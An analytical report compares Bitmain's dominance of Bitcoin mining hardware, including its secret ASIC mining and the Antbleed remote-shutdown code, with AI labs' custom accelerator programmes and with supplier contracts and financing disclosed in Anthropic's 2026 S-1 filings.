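Bitmain applied to list its shares in Hong Kong in September 2018, and its prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed view of the business. Frost & Sullivan, a consulting firm that did research for the prospectus, estimated that Bitmain accounted for 74.5% of global mining hardware sales by value in 2017, according to Euromoney's *Bitmain listing lifts lid on crypto finances*. CoinDesk's *Antbleed* had reported estimates that Bitmain produced 70% of all mining chips. These figures are similar but may not be independent, because *The Looming Threat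 of China* (2018), a study of Chinese influence on Bitcoin, attributes a 70% figure for 2017 to Bitmain itself.

Bitmain mined with few of the machines it made. Hardware sales grew from 79% of its revenue in 2015 to 94% in the first half of 2018, according to CoinDesk's *Bitmain By the Numbers* (2018). Its own mining brought in about $94 million in those six months, roughly 3% of revenue. Selling a machine passes much of the risk of a fall in the bitcoin price to the buyer. Bitmain still bore some of that risk, and it wrote down its unsold stock by $252.7 million in the same period.

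Bitmain had more influence through mining pools, which combine many owners' machines and share the rewards. It ran two of the largest, BTC.com and Antpool, which together had 37.1% of Bitcoin's hashrate, and it had invested in a third, ViaBTC. A pool's operator usually chooses which payments go into a block, so it could exclude some. But the pool's members own their machines and can move them to another pool almost immediately.

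### Did Bitmain favour itself?

Much of the case against Bitmain comes from David Vorick, who ran a small rival chipmaker called Obelisk. In May 2018 he argued that a well-funded company would sell a money-printing machine only for more than it expected to print with it (quoted in SciTekNews, *Insiders Reveal ASIC Mining to be Inevitable For Cryptocurrency*, 2018). Monero's developers had chosen a formula that was supposed to make ASICs impractical, but Vorick wrote that secret ASICs had supplied more than half of that currency's hashrate for almost a year (quoted in DSHR's Blog, 2018).

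There is good evidence that the secret machines existed. BitMEX's *New Ethereum Miner Could be a Game Changer* shows that Monero's hashrate grew by about 300% in 90 days in early 2018, much more than its price rise could explain. After the developers announced a change to the formula, Bitmain started selling Monero ASICs. The hashrate dropped sharply when the change took effect. A version of the currency that kept the old formula was worth less than Monero but had a higher hashrate, probably because the ASICs could mine little else.

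None of this proves who owned the machines, though the timing of Bitmain's sales is suspicious. Jihan Wu, Bitmain's co-founder, denied that the company ever mined with a new model before release, apart from small tests. He said in an interview with Hackett, Roberts and Wieczner (2018), in *Bitcoin Billionaires, R3's Woes, and 'Silicon Valley' Blockchain Advisors*, that many companies could have designed such a chip.

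In July 2018 Bitmain announced a "zero tolerance policy" on secret mining and promised to publish its own hashrate every 30 days. According to CoinDesk's *Bitmain Discloses 88% Reduction In Own Bitcoin Mining Power*, Bitmain's figures showed its share of Bitcoin's hashrate falling from about 4% in April 2019 to 0.4% a month later. By December 2019 its share was back to roughly 1%. Bitmain did not explain the fall in May. It was advertising contracts that let customers rent mining power from its machines, so some machines may have changed owner on paper while Bitmain kept running them. Bitmain was the only source for these figures, and some Bitcoin users said publicly that they didn't believe them.

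Vorick also accused Bitmain of flooding the market with machines for mining Sia, the currency he had helped create, and of obstructing Obelisk's manufacturing in China. Bitmain (2018) replied that Vorick had twice admitted in his article to having no evidence of obstruction, and that it had limited first-batch buyers to one machine each. A customer commented under the reply that his machine's income had fallen from $11 a day to about $2 by the time he had set it up. Even if a maker treats all buyers equally, it affects how much competition they face by deciding how many machines to sell.

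There is less evidence that Bitmain favoured particular buyers. *On Subversive Miner Strategies and Block Withholding Attack in Bitcoin Digital Currency* (2014) warned that ASIC makers could hold back deliveries for a year or claim to choose the first recipients by lottery, but it did not find that Bitmain had done either. Bitmain promised to ship to customers in the order they paid, and to publish quantities and payment times for the first batch of each new model.

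In November 2018 customers sued Bitmain in California for $5 million, alleging that its machines mined for Bitmain on the customers' electricity until the customers finished setting them up, according to *Bitmain Customers File $5 Million Lawsuit* (BreakerMag, 2018). In August 2022 a federal judge in San Jose refused to dismiss a class action with a similar allegation against a Chinese maker of bitcoin mining machines, according to *Judge Won't Dismiss Putative UCL Class Action Against Chinese Bitcoin Mine Maker* (Mealey's, 2022). This was probably the same case. The ruling let the claim proceed without deciding whether it was true.

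### The remote-shutdown code

In April 2017, an anonymous researcher told a reporter that Bitmain could switch off its customers' machines. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitmain Can Remotely Shut Down Your Antminer (and Everyone Else's)* estimated that the code that allowed this, soon nicknamed Antbleed, could take about half of Bitcoin's hashrate offline.

Every one to eleven minutes, a machine sent its serial number and network addresses to a Bitmain server. If the server replied "false", the machine stopped mining. Because each machine identified itself, Bitmain could have shut down a single customer's machines. Brave New Coin explained that the code did not check whether the reply came from Bitmain, so a hacker who intercepted the connection could also have shut machines down.

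Bitmain said the feature was meant to help owners shut down stolen machines. It cited three cases of hosting companies keeping machines they didn't own, including some of Bitmain's own in Canada. It said its engineers had never finished the feature and had shut down the test server in December 2016, but had left the code in five models by mistake. Bitmain apologised and released new firmware, the software built into the machine, which each owner had to install by hand. Independent developers had already published a one-line fix. Bitmain planned to finish the feature later, turned off by default and controlled from the customer's own server.

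No evidence emerged that anyone had used the code to stop a customer's machine, and Bitmain's explanation is plausible. But the episode weakens the assumption that a supplier has little control over chips once a lab has bought them. Researchers could find the code because Bitmain had published the source code of its firmware. A hidden switch inside a chip, or in firmware that the supplier kept private, would be harder to find. Some governments have considered requiring similar controls in AI chips.

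Miners have since become less dependent on manufacturers for software. In the Cambridge survey, more than half of the hashrate in June 2024 came from machines running third-party firmware.

### The market since 2018

Bitmain's application to list in Hong Kong expired in March 2019, and the company never listed there. By June 2020 analysts were describing its dominance as fading, according to TFTC's *ASIC manufacturer landscape* (2020), and MicroBT, another Chinese company, had become its main rival. In June 2024 Bitmain's machines still supplied 82% of the hashrate in the Cambridge survey, compared with 15% for MicroBT and 2.1% for Canaan. These shares give an HHI of about 6,950. They measure installed machines at companies with 48% of the network, and the survey probably overrepresented American miners, so the 82% does not show that Bitmain's share rose from its 74.5% of sales in 2017.

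Newer makers include Bitdeer, which grew out of Bitmain, and the American companies Auradine and Proto. Some have pre-orders and backing from established mining companies, much as AI labs support new chip designers. By the end of 2025, five makers had broadly similar machines in terms of efficiency, and buyers had more bargaining power than makers, according to TheEnergyMag's *From Exahash to Gigawatt* (2026). MicroBT's founder, Yang Zuoxing, said in mid-2026 that profit margins on machines had plunged, according to the Chinese mining news digest *吴说 7 月矿业资讯* (吴说区块链, 2026).

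Makers of Bitcoin mining machines mined more for themselves when sales weakened. In *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies*, Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah (2021) found little overlap between making machines and mining, and noted that Canaan had a policy against mining for itself. By September 2025, Canaan was expanding its own mining, and Bitmain and Bitdeer were switching on machines they had not sold, according to TheEnergyMag (2025). Theory suggests that a supplier has the strongest reason to keep chips from rivals during a shortage. Here the makers had a surplus, so they could run unsold machines without giving up sales. Their customers still lost income because the extra machines took part of the fixed mining reward.

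Bitmain also sells machines that are already running at American sites. In April 2025 a customer agreed to buy 6,933 of them in Tennessee for about $20.8 million. The customer later sued, alleging that Bitmain had failed to repair faulty machines and wrongly ended the contract, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitmain Sued Over $20.8M Tennessee "On-Rack" Bitcoin Hashrate Sale* (2025). Such a buyer depends on Bitmain almost as much as a lab that rents chips depends on its cloud company.

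Mining is still concentrated in a few pools, though Bitmain has lost ground. In late 2024 the American pool Foundry had 35.8% of the hashrate, Antpool 19.5%, ViaBTC 13.5% and F2Pool 9.4%. Actual concentration may be higher, because some smaller pools let another pool choose the payments in their blocks. Ownership of the machines is harder to trace. Four listed companies earned nearly 20% of the rewards in July 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Update* (2025), but there is no comparable figure for 2018.

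Economists disagree about how concentrated Bitcoin mining was likely to become. Arnosti and Weinberg's *Bitcoin* (2018) shows that if one miner's computing power costs 20% less than another's, and both choose to mine, the miner with lower costs must control at least 20% of the network. Capponi and colleagues' model limits how much cheap electricity each miner can get, which keeps the largest miners from expanding indefinitely. Smaller miners in the model also gain more from better hardware because they start with worse machines.

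Government action moved the miners more than the chipmakers. After China cracked down on mining in 2021, the United States became the largest host, with 75% of the activity in the Cambridge survey and 36% by another estimate. Chinese companies still make most of the machines, and American tariffs now raise the machines' cost. Many American miners have also begun leasing their sites and power to AI companies, a shift that was under way by 2025 and sped up in 2026. By late July 2026, Bitcoin's hashrate was about 12% below its peak, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026).

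### How far the comparison with AI holds

A mining machine earns the same for anyone who pays the same for electricity, so its maker can compete with its customers once it has a building and a power contract. An AI accelerator is worth much less to an owner without a good model and people who want to use it. Nvidia would need to build a frontier lab to compete with OpenAI, whereas Google already has one. Vorick's argument about money-printing machines therefore applies better to Google than to Nvidia.

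Bitcoin miners compete for a fixed reward, but AI services can attract new customers. A lab that gets more chips may enlarge the market, so the supplier's own lab may lose less than the other lab gains.

Every Bitcoin mining machine computes the same SHA-256 formula, so a miner can replace a Bitmain machine with one from MicroBT without rewriting code. Bitmain still kept most of the market. The Cambridge report attributes the difficulty of entering the market to the capital, expertise and foundry access a newcomer needs. This suggests that portable software could give AI labs more bargaining power without bringing in many new chip suppliers.

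Mining is also easier to observe than AI training. Anyone can check a new block almost instantly and work out the total hashrate from the pace at which blocks appear. Even so, secret machines apparently mined Monero for months, because the public record does not show what hardware miners use or who owns it. Outsiders cannot see most AI training runs at all. If a supplier gave its own lab new accelerators six months early, rival labs might find out only by comparing delivery dates or noticing a sudden improvement in that lab's models. However, a large lab can write delivery dates into its contract, which a hobbyist buying one mining machine could not do.

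Early access to new chips could matter for longer in AI than in Bitcoin mining. Doubling the number of mining machines only doubles the expected reward, and a miner's lead fades when others get the same machines. A lab that trains a better model first can use it to win customers, buy more chips and speed up its research, and it may keep that lead after its rivals receive the same chips.

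## Case studies of chips built for particular AI labs

Google, like Bitmain, supplies its chips to its competitors. OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic have other arrangements. The table shows where the four programmes stood in late 2026.

| | Google's TPU | OpenAI's Jalapeño | Amazon's Trainium | Anthropic's planned chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Google | OpenAI | Amazon, with input from Anthropic | Anthropic |
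| Physical design | Broadcom and MediaTek help Google | Broadcom | Marvell and Alchip help Amazon | No partner announced |
| Foundry | TSMC | Reportedly TSMC | TSMC | Reportedly Samsung |
| Main use | Training and inference | Inference | Training and inference | Probably inference |
| Outside customers | Nearly 100, some of whom buy the hardware | None announced | Anyone who rents from Amazon's cloud | None |
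| In use | Gemini, part of Claude and others; no published total | Test samples, with first deployment due by the end of 2026 | Over one million Trainium2 chips at Anthropic alone by April 2026 | Nothing yet |

### Google's TPU

Google began using its first TPU in 2015, only in its own data centres. The chip could run finished models but not train new ones. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) names voice recognition and translation among the services that needed it. Later generations could also train models, and in 2018 Google started renting TPUs to cloud customers.

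For years afterwards, outside labs could use TPUs only in Google's cloud. Then smaller cloud companies such as Fluidstack began running them in their own data centres (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). In 2026 Google started selling TPUs directly to some customers. Oracle (2026) announced in October that it would offer them from 2027, making it the first large cloud company besides Google to do so. Vahdat says TPUs have nearly 100 customers, including frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities.

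Some of the largest TPU customers build models that compete with Google's. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to one million TPUs, and in April 2026 it added an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several more gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Meta now serves AI models to its users on TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. A new version of SGLang uses TorchTPU, so developers can run PyTorch models on TPUs with little rewriting.

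OpenAI has been slower to commit to TPUs. It had begun renting them by June 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026). Parekh recalls that OpenAI then said it had no current plans to use them, and that a new deal with Nvidia followed. This fits the theory that a lab can use a supplier it hardly buys from as leverage over its main one, though nothing shows that the TPUs led to the Nvidia deal. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) also reported the plan, adding that the terms were not final. Each relied on one unnamed person, possibly the same one. OpenAI has also advertised for an engineer to adapt its frontier models to TPUs, for training as well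 as inference, which makes a serious purchase more likely.

Google's behaviour is the best available evidence on whether a company that owns both a chip designer and an AI lab will supply rival labs. So far it has sold chips to them, even during a shortage, when such a company in theory has the most reason to keep its chips for itself. The most likely explanation is that the rivals have other suppliers. Anthropic could replace many of its TPUs with Trainium or Nvidia chips, so if Google refused to sell, it would lose the profit on the chips without slowing Anthropic much. Google also benefits from selling because it owns shares in Anthropic and because outside orders spread the cost of designing each generation over more chips.

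The test is incomplete because Google has yet to deliver most of what it has promised. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to record only a small part of the revenue from its TPU sales agreements in 2026 and nearly all the rest in 2027, according to Reuters. Google still kept most of its TPUs for itself in July 2026, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Outsiders also cannot see whether Google DeepMind gets each generation first. Because DeepMind helps shape the chips, Gemini has an advantage even if every customer receives them on the same day.

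Rivals that buy TPUs outright are better protected than those that rent them, but they still depend on Google for compiler updates and the next generation of hardware.

Google also has an interest in making the business sound large. Thomas Kurian, who runs its cloud division, told investors that its TPU sales were twice those of the nearest comparable cloud company, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). In its results for the next quarter, Alphabet described TPU sales as a meaningful contributor to growth but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

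### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Much of OpenAI's chip expertise came from Google. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, used to work on TPUs, and other former Google employees helped create Jalapeño, according to Bloomberg.

Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, write that design work began in mid-2024 and that tape-out came about 16 months after the first hiring, which puts it in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI and Broadcom announced their 10-gigawatt plan in October 2025, so they had probably almost finished the first chip by then. The announcement rested on a term sheet, which sets out the main points of a deal before the full contract.

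When OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026, it gave a shorter time of nine months from initial design to tape-out. The nine- and 16-month figures can both be right if the nine months exclude hiring a team and deciding what to build. The shorter figure is a better measure of how quickly the engineers worked, but a lab without a chip team would find the 16-month figure more useful.

OpenAI and Broadcom have not said who orders the chips from the foundry. Broadcom probably does, because it has agreed to deliver complete racks. Press reports in 2025 named TSMC as the foundry.

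Jalapeño is for inference only. Its fastest mode uses four-bit numbers, which saves energy. A finished model can usually tolerate the rounding, but training adds up very many tiny adjustments, which rounding can erase. Tom's Hardware therefore doubts that the format is precise enough for training. OpenAI told Axios (*OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*) that it was considering using its own chips for training and that Nvidia remained a key partner, especially for that work. For now, Jalapeño can reduce what OpenAI spends on answering users, but it cannot replace the chips OpenAI needs to train its next model.

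OpenAI had not put the chip into regular service by late October 2026, when Reuters reported that deployment was still planned for the end of the year. Broadcom expected the first commercial use to be at Microsoft and other partners, while OpenAI expected large volumes only in 2027, according to Axios. The full plan is enormous. Each chip uses 700 watts, so 10 gigawatts could power at most

10,000,000,000 / 700 ≈ 14 million chips

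The real number would be much lower, because cooling, networking and other equipment also need electricity and later generations may use more power per chip. But even a tenth of the estimate would be far above the 50,000 chips needed to recover the cost of a $500 million design in the earlier example.

It is unclear whether other labs will be able to use Jalapeño. Oracle intends to install it in its cloud, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026), which cites CNBC. Oracle might rent the chips to its own customers, but it also hosts computing for OpenAI and could be installing them for OpenAI's use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that Microsoft could use OpenAI's chip designs in its own programme.

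### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip start-up, in 2015 and announced the first Trainium chip in 2020. The third generation became available in December 2025.

Anthropic's role in designing Trainium is less clear than its role as a customer. In November 2024, Anthropic said its engineers were writing low-level kernels for Trainium, contributing to Amazon's software and working with Annapurna on future generations of the chip. Neither company has published a list of features Anthropic requested, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic shaped the architecture or mostly helped Amazon use it effectively.

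Anthropic's use of Trainium is better documented. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it was training and serving Claude on more than one million Trainium2 chips, and expected to have nearly a gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of the year. Many of the chips are in Project Rainier, a very large group of data centres that Amazon built for this work. The chip count is Anthropic's own, not an independent one, but the company's growth would be hard to explain without a great deal of hardware.

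The same agreement covers up to 5 gigawatts and commits Anthropic to Amazon's technology for ten years, including chips up to Trainium4, which Anthropic could not yet test when it signed. Such a commitment exposes a buyer to hold-up, although Amazon also needs a customer large enough to justify each new generation. Anthropic can shift some work to TPUs and Nvidia GPUs if Trainium4 disappoints, but it would still owe Amazon the money it had committed.

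Amazon is free to rent Trainium to Anthropic's competitors, and Parekh lists Amazon's chips among those that OpenAI uses. If Anthropic's engineers improve Trainium, OpenAI may benefit too. This limits how much the partnership can concentrate computing power in one lab, and it may help explain why Anthropic wants its own chip.

### Anthropic's own chip team

Anthropic confirmed on 5 August 2026 that it was building a team to design a chip alongside its future models. SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) explains that a chip with slightly more memory than a model needs wastes money, and one with slightly less slows the model down. A lab that plans the chip and the model together can avoid both problems. SiliconANGLE expects the chip to be for inference, which is often an AI company's largest computing expense.

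Anthropic has not named a design partner or a foundry. The Information reported earlier in the summer that Samsung might make the chip. Samsung has a much smaller share of the foundry business than TSMC, so a large order would matter more to it. Using Samsung would spare Anthropic from competing with Nvidia and Google for TSMC's manufacturing capacity. But Samsung also makes high-bandwidth memory, and if Anthropic bought both the processor and the memory there, it would replace some of its dependence on TSMC with dependence on Samsung.

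Anthropic's chip project is at an early stage. If it started in August 2026 and moved as quickly as OpenAI's, it would reach tape-out around the end of 2027 and large volumes in 2029. It may have started earlier, since rumours of it appeared in April. Until its chips are made in large volumes, the project mostly affects negotiations. Liu (2026), in *Anthropic bets on in-house chips, reshaping ASIC orders*, expects it to affect what Anthropic buys and how orders divide among the companies that help design custom chips.

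### Meta, Microsoft and the Musk companies

Meta designs a family of accelerators called MTIA with help from Broadcom. It introduced them in 2023 for ranking posts and advertisements, and has since worked on versions for generative AI. Meta still buys many Nvidia GPUs and now uses TPUs as well, so its own chips are evidently not sufficient for its needs, despite its several years of chip experience and one of the world's largest computing budgets.

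Microsoft announced its first Maia accelerator in 2023 and Maia 200, a chip for inference, in January 2026. It uses Maia chips in its own data centres for its products and for OpenAI's models. Microsoft decides which chips run a service, so an outside lab can benefit from Maia without choosing it. Microsoft said that Maia 200 did 30% more work per dollar than its newest existing hardware. Like the other companies' figures, this one depends on prices and workloads that outsiders can't see.

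Elon Musk's companies have been less consistent. Tesla designs the chips that run its cars, but these chips are not accelerators for frontier models. It also developed a training computer called Dojo, disbanded the team in August 2025, and then planned to revive the project in early 2026. xAI, the lab that makes Grok and now part of SpaceX, has trained its models mainly on Nvidia GPUs. In March 2026 Musk announced plans for a chip factory in Texas, called Terafab, to supply Tesla and SpaceX. Google, OpenAI and Amazon all leave chip manufacturing to foundries, so a working Terafab would give xAI closer integration with chipmaking than any other AI lab has. But manufacturing is the hardest part of the chip industry to enter, and Musk's projects often run late.

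### Broadcom behind several labs

Besides its work with Google, OpenAI and Meta, Broadcom leases TPU systems to Anthropic, according to Parekh. The developers of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude therefore all use or plan to use accelerators that Broadcom helped to design. Among the large chip programmes, Amazon's is the main one whose accelerators Broadcom did not help to design.

A design partner knows the chip's layout and may also control the lab's access to manufacturing capacity, because a partner that sells finished chips usually orders the wafers and packaging itself. A lab that left Broadcom would own its architecture but might have to find new capacity at TSMC during a shortage. The contract could give the lab a right to the capacity Broadcom had ordered, but the published announcements do not describe such a right.

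Networking also ties OpenAI to Broadcom. OpenAI announced that its racks would use Broadcom's equipment for all their connections, and Tom's Hardware reports that Jalapeño systems link up to 2,048 chips through Broadcom switches. The switches use Ethernet, a standard that many manufacturers support, so OpenAI could probably replace them more easily than it could replace the chip's layout. Replacing them would probably also be easier than it would be for an Nvidia customer to replace Nvidia's own network.

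Broadcom has no AI lab, so it would gain no users by withholding supply from one customer to favour another. In this respect it is a safer supplier than Google. It could still charge a locked-in customer more, and in a shortage it could serve its largest customers first. It also learns years before the public what several competing labs plan to build. Chip companies normally protect such information with confidentiality agreements and separate teams, and there is no evidence that Broadcom has misused it.

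Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, argues that companies that want to lead in AI should not rely on another company's GPU, telling Axios that the chip was "such a key part". Tan earns money when labs follow this advice and rely on Broadcom instead. The change helps a lab if it gives the lab more choice than before. That is probably true of OpenAI, which buys from Nvidia and has arrangements with AMD, Cerebras, Amazon and Broadcom, but it would not be true of a lab that put everything into one custom chip.

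Google added MediaTek as a second partner, while Meta moved closer to Broadcom. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, joined Meta's board in 2024, which gave Meta access to his experience but also meant that one of its directors ran a supplier.

### What the performance claims are worth

Chip designers choose which tests to publish. Google reported in 2017 that its first TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast as comparable CPUs and GPUs. The GPU in that comparison was Nvidia's K80, and Nvidia soon replied with figures for a much newer model. Both companies may have measured correctly, but a reader who saw only one company's figures would have learned little about which chip to buy.

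OpenAI's results for Jalapeño need the same caution. It reported up to 1.9 times as much work per watt and up to 3.6 times lower delay, using three models that anyone can download, according to Free Press Journal's *We Made A Chip And It Is Fast* (2026). Published specifications make the energy figure plausible. Jalapeño can do up to 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations a second at 700 watts, and Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra can do about 15 quadrillion at 1,400 watts:

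Jalapeño: 13,400 trillion / 700 W ≈ 19 trillion operations per second per watt  
Blackwell Ultra: 15,000 trillion / 1,400 W ≈ 11 trillion operations per second per watt

The ratio of the two chips' peak speeds is about 1.8, but real programs spend much of their time moving data. The chips also use slightly different four-bit formats.

Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis provide the closest thing to an independent test. OpenAI invited them to its laboratory, where they watched Jalapeño run their benchmark. Jalapeño did more work per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell in almost every setting, even though only the Blackwell results used a technique that produces several words at once. They also checked that the models were equally accurate on a set of maths problems, in case the chip gained speed by losing accuracy.

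They acknowledge that OpenAI supplied all the numbers, that they did not run the full benchmark, and that they had not seen results for their preferred test, which imitates long conversations with AI agents. Such conversations put more strain on memory and on the software that directs requests, and a system that does well on short questions can still do badly on these.

Which Nvidia chip Jalapeño is compared with matters even more. When OpenAI published its results, Nvidia was already replacing Blackwell with Rubin, which uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, while OpenAI had only samples of its chip. Shan and colleagues cite Nvidia's launch claim that a Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as an early Blackwell system. OpenAI's figure of 1.9 comes from different tests, so dividing one figure by the other would not show how Rubin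 compares with Jalapeño. Still, a chip that clearly beats Blackwell may not beat what Nvidia is selling by the time that chip is available in volume.

No comparable public test supports Amazon's claim that Trainium offers high performance at significantly lower cost. Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, so it can compare them on the same models, and it has committed to more of all three. OpenAI reportedly wants TPUs even though it has designed its own chip. These choices suggest that all of the chips are good enough for frontier work, but they don't show which is best, because a lab may accept whatever it can get in a shortage and some suppliers have invested in their customers.

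### Does AI make chip design cheaper?

OpenAI credits its own models with speeding up parts of Jalapeño's design. It also credits Broadcom's experience and close work between OpenAI's hardware and software engineers. It has not said how many months or engineers the models saved. SiliconANGLE attributes the nine-month schedule to automation, which goes further than OpenAI's announcement. Shan and colleagues believe AI did contribute, but also point to OpenAI's heavy spending, sensible design choices and exceptional team. No one has built the same chip without AI for comparison.

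Verification, the work of finding errors before a chip goes to the foundry, could offer larger savings. It takes up a big part of most chip projects, and a missed error can delay a chip by months. Anthropic's job advertisements describe simulated environments in which Claude can learn to test new designs, according to SiliconANGLE. They emphasise formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a circuit behaves correctly for every possible input. A computer can check such a proof, so an AI system can try many approaches without a person judging each one. Current models are strong at both programming and proof, which suits them to this work.

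OpenAI and Anthropic also have reasons to sound optimistic about how well their models design chips. OpenAI sells the models that it says helped design Jalapeño. Anthropic has promoted Claude's chip design skills to prospective investors, according to The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors*. Anthropic has not yet produced a chip that would let anyone judge those skills.

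Even large savings on design would remove only part of the cost of entry. Halving the $500 million design bill in the earlier example would cut the break-even number from 50,000 chips to 25,000, but the lab would still need manufacturing capacity and software. For Jalapeño, the nine months in which AI could speed up the design are less than a third of the time between 2024, when OpenAI started hiring, and 2027, when it expects large volumes. The wait for the factory and the tests on finished chips are harder to shorten.

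Cheaper design might still help newcomers, because the models are available to almost everyone. OpenAI says it used the same models it offers its customers. A chip start-up can pay for them without training a frontier model of its own, so this advantage need not stay with the largest labs, though it may if they keep their best design tools private.

The labs that have started chip programmes so far were already large. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users when it announced its plan with Broadcom, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $30 billion before it confirmed its chip team. No new frontier lab has entered the market by designing a chip first. But large labs can help independent chip designers by buying from them. OpenAI uses chips from Cerebras, which makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, and Oracle plans to install them in its cloud. A small lab could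 then rent an accelerator that might not have found enough customers without OpenAI.

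## What company filings show about supply contracts and financing

AI labs and their suppliers usually give one very large number and few terms when they announce a deal. Anthropic disclosed many more terms in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. An American company that does this must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission describing its business and risks, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) was the first version, followed in November by three amendments and a final prospectus. Several of the sums grew between versions. Together, these filings are the fullest public record of how one lab depends on its suppliers.

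### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments came to $900.9 billion by the amendment of 10 November, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

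Almost a third of the total is minimum commitments to three cloud companies that also build AI models. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Microsoft minimum, which runs to June 2033, rose from $44.9 billion to $47.2 billion in the final prospectus, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

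Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by the deadline, it would have to pay roughly another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. With Microsoft, it can also cancel blocks of capacity that are never delivered. It cannot leave because demand for Claude falls or another company offers a better chip.

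Anthropic probably accepted such strict terms because looser ones cost more. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. This spending was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

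These long commitments are risky because Anthropic's own customers have made few such commitments. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans around a low growth forecast that it should beat about nine times in ten.

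Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $117.6 billion more, before fees, from its share sales in November (Anthropic, 2026). Together that is about three and a half times what it owes over the following year, but only a little over half of what it owes by the end of 2030.

The actual total could be higher or lower than $900.9 billion. About $213.8 billion of the previous total of $895.4 billion came from agreements that were still cancellable or depended on unmet conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). But Anthropic left out extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which it expects to cost between $125 billion and $150 billion.

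### Contracts that either side can cancel

Anthropic also rents Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, whose xAI lab makes Grok. Under the original deal, made in May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company could cancel on 90 days' notice (SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison 2026). The two have since signed more agreements, worth up to $120.5 billion in all. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which should be in December 2026. Neither company can cancel until early 2027, after which the 90-day rule applies.

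SpaceX would receive $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. The three cloud minimums, spread evenly over their terms, total about $35 billion a year. Three months of the SpaceX deal would cost $9.3 billion, while Anthropic's entire bill for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter was $9.9 billion.

The right to cancel helps Anthropic if demand falls. But SpaceX has the same right, and it could decide that it needs the GPUs for Grok. Anthropic would then have three months to replace what may be its largest single source of computing. The long cloud contracts are much worse for Anthropic if it has too much capacity, but they should protect it better in a shortage.

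SpaceX would also lose a lot by cancelling. Anthropic's yearly payments equal about 63% of SpaceX's revenue, compared with about 4% for Google, 2% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If mutual dependence discourages hold-up, these payments alone give Google, Microsoft and Amazon little reason to treat Anthropic well. Google and Amazon have another reason because they own a large part of Anthropic.

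### How suppliers finance the lab that pays them

Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under a March 2026 agreement and promised up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until the end of 2030. Google can delay this money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, though Anthropic says it has beaten them in the past. Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of shares in April and promised up to $15 billion more, which it pays in steps of $5 billion as the computing capacity under its contracts with Anthropic reaches agreed milestones.

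In November, seven suppliers bought $26.0 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. Google and Nvidia each paid $10.0 billion, AMD paid $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Microsoft and the memory maker Micron paid $1.0 billion each. TSMC's investment arm paid $500 million. Google's purchase counts towards the $20 billion it had promised, so about half of that should remain.

Amazon's older investment is far more valuable. Amazon still held $6.2 billion of loans to Anthropic that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. If some of the loans never convert, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their other contracts.

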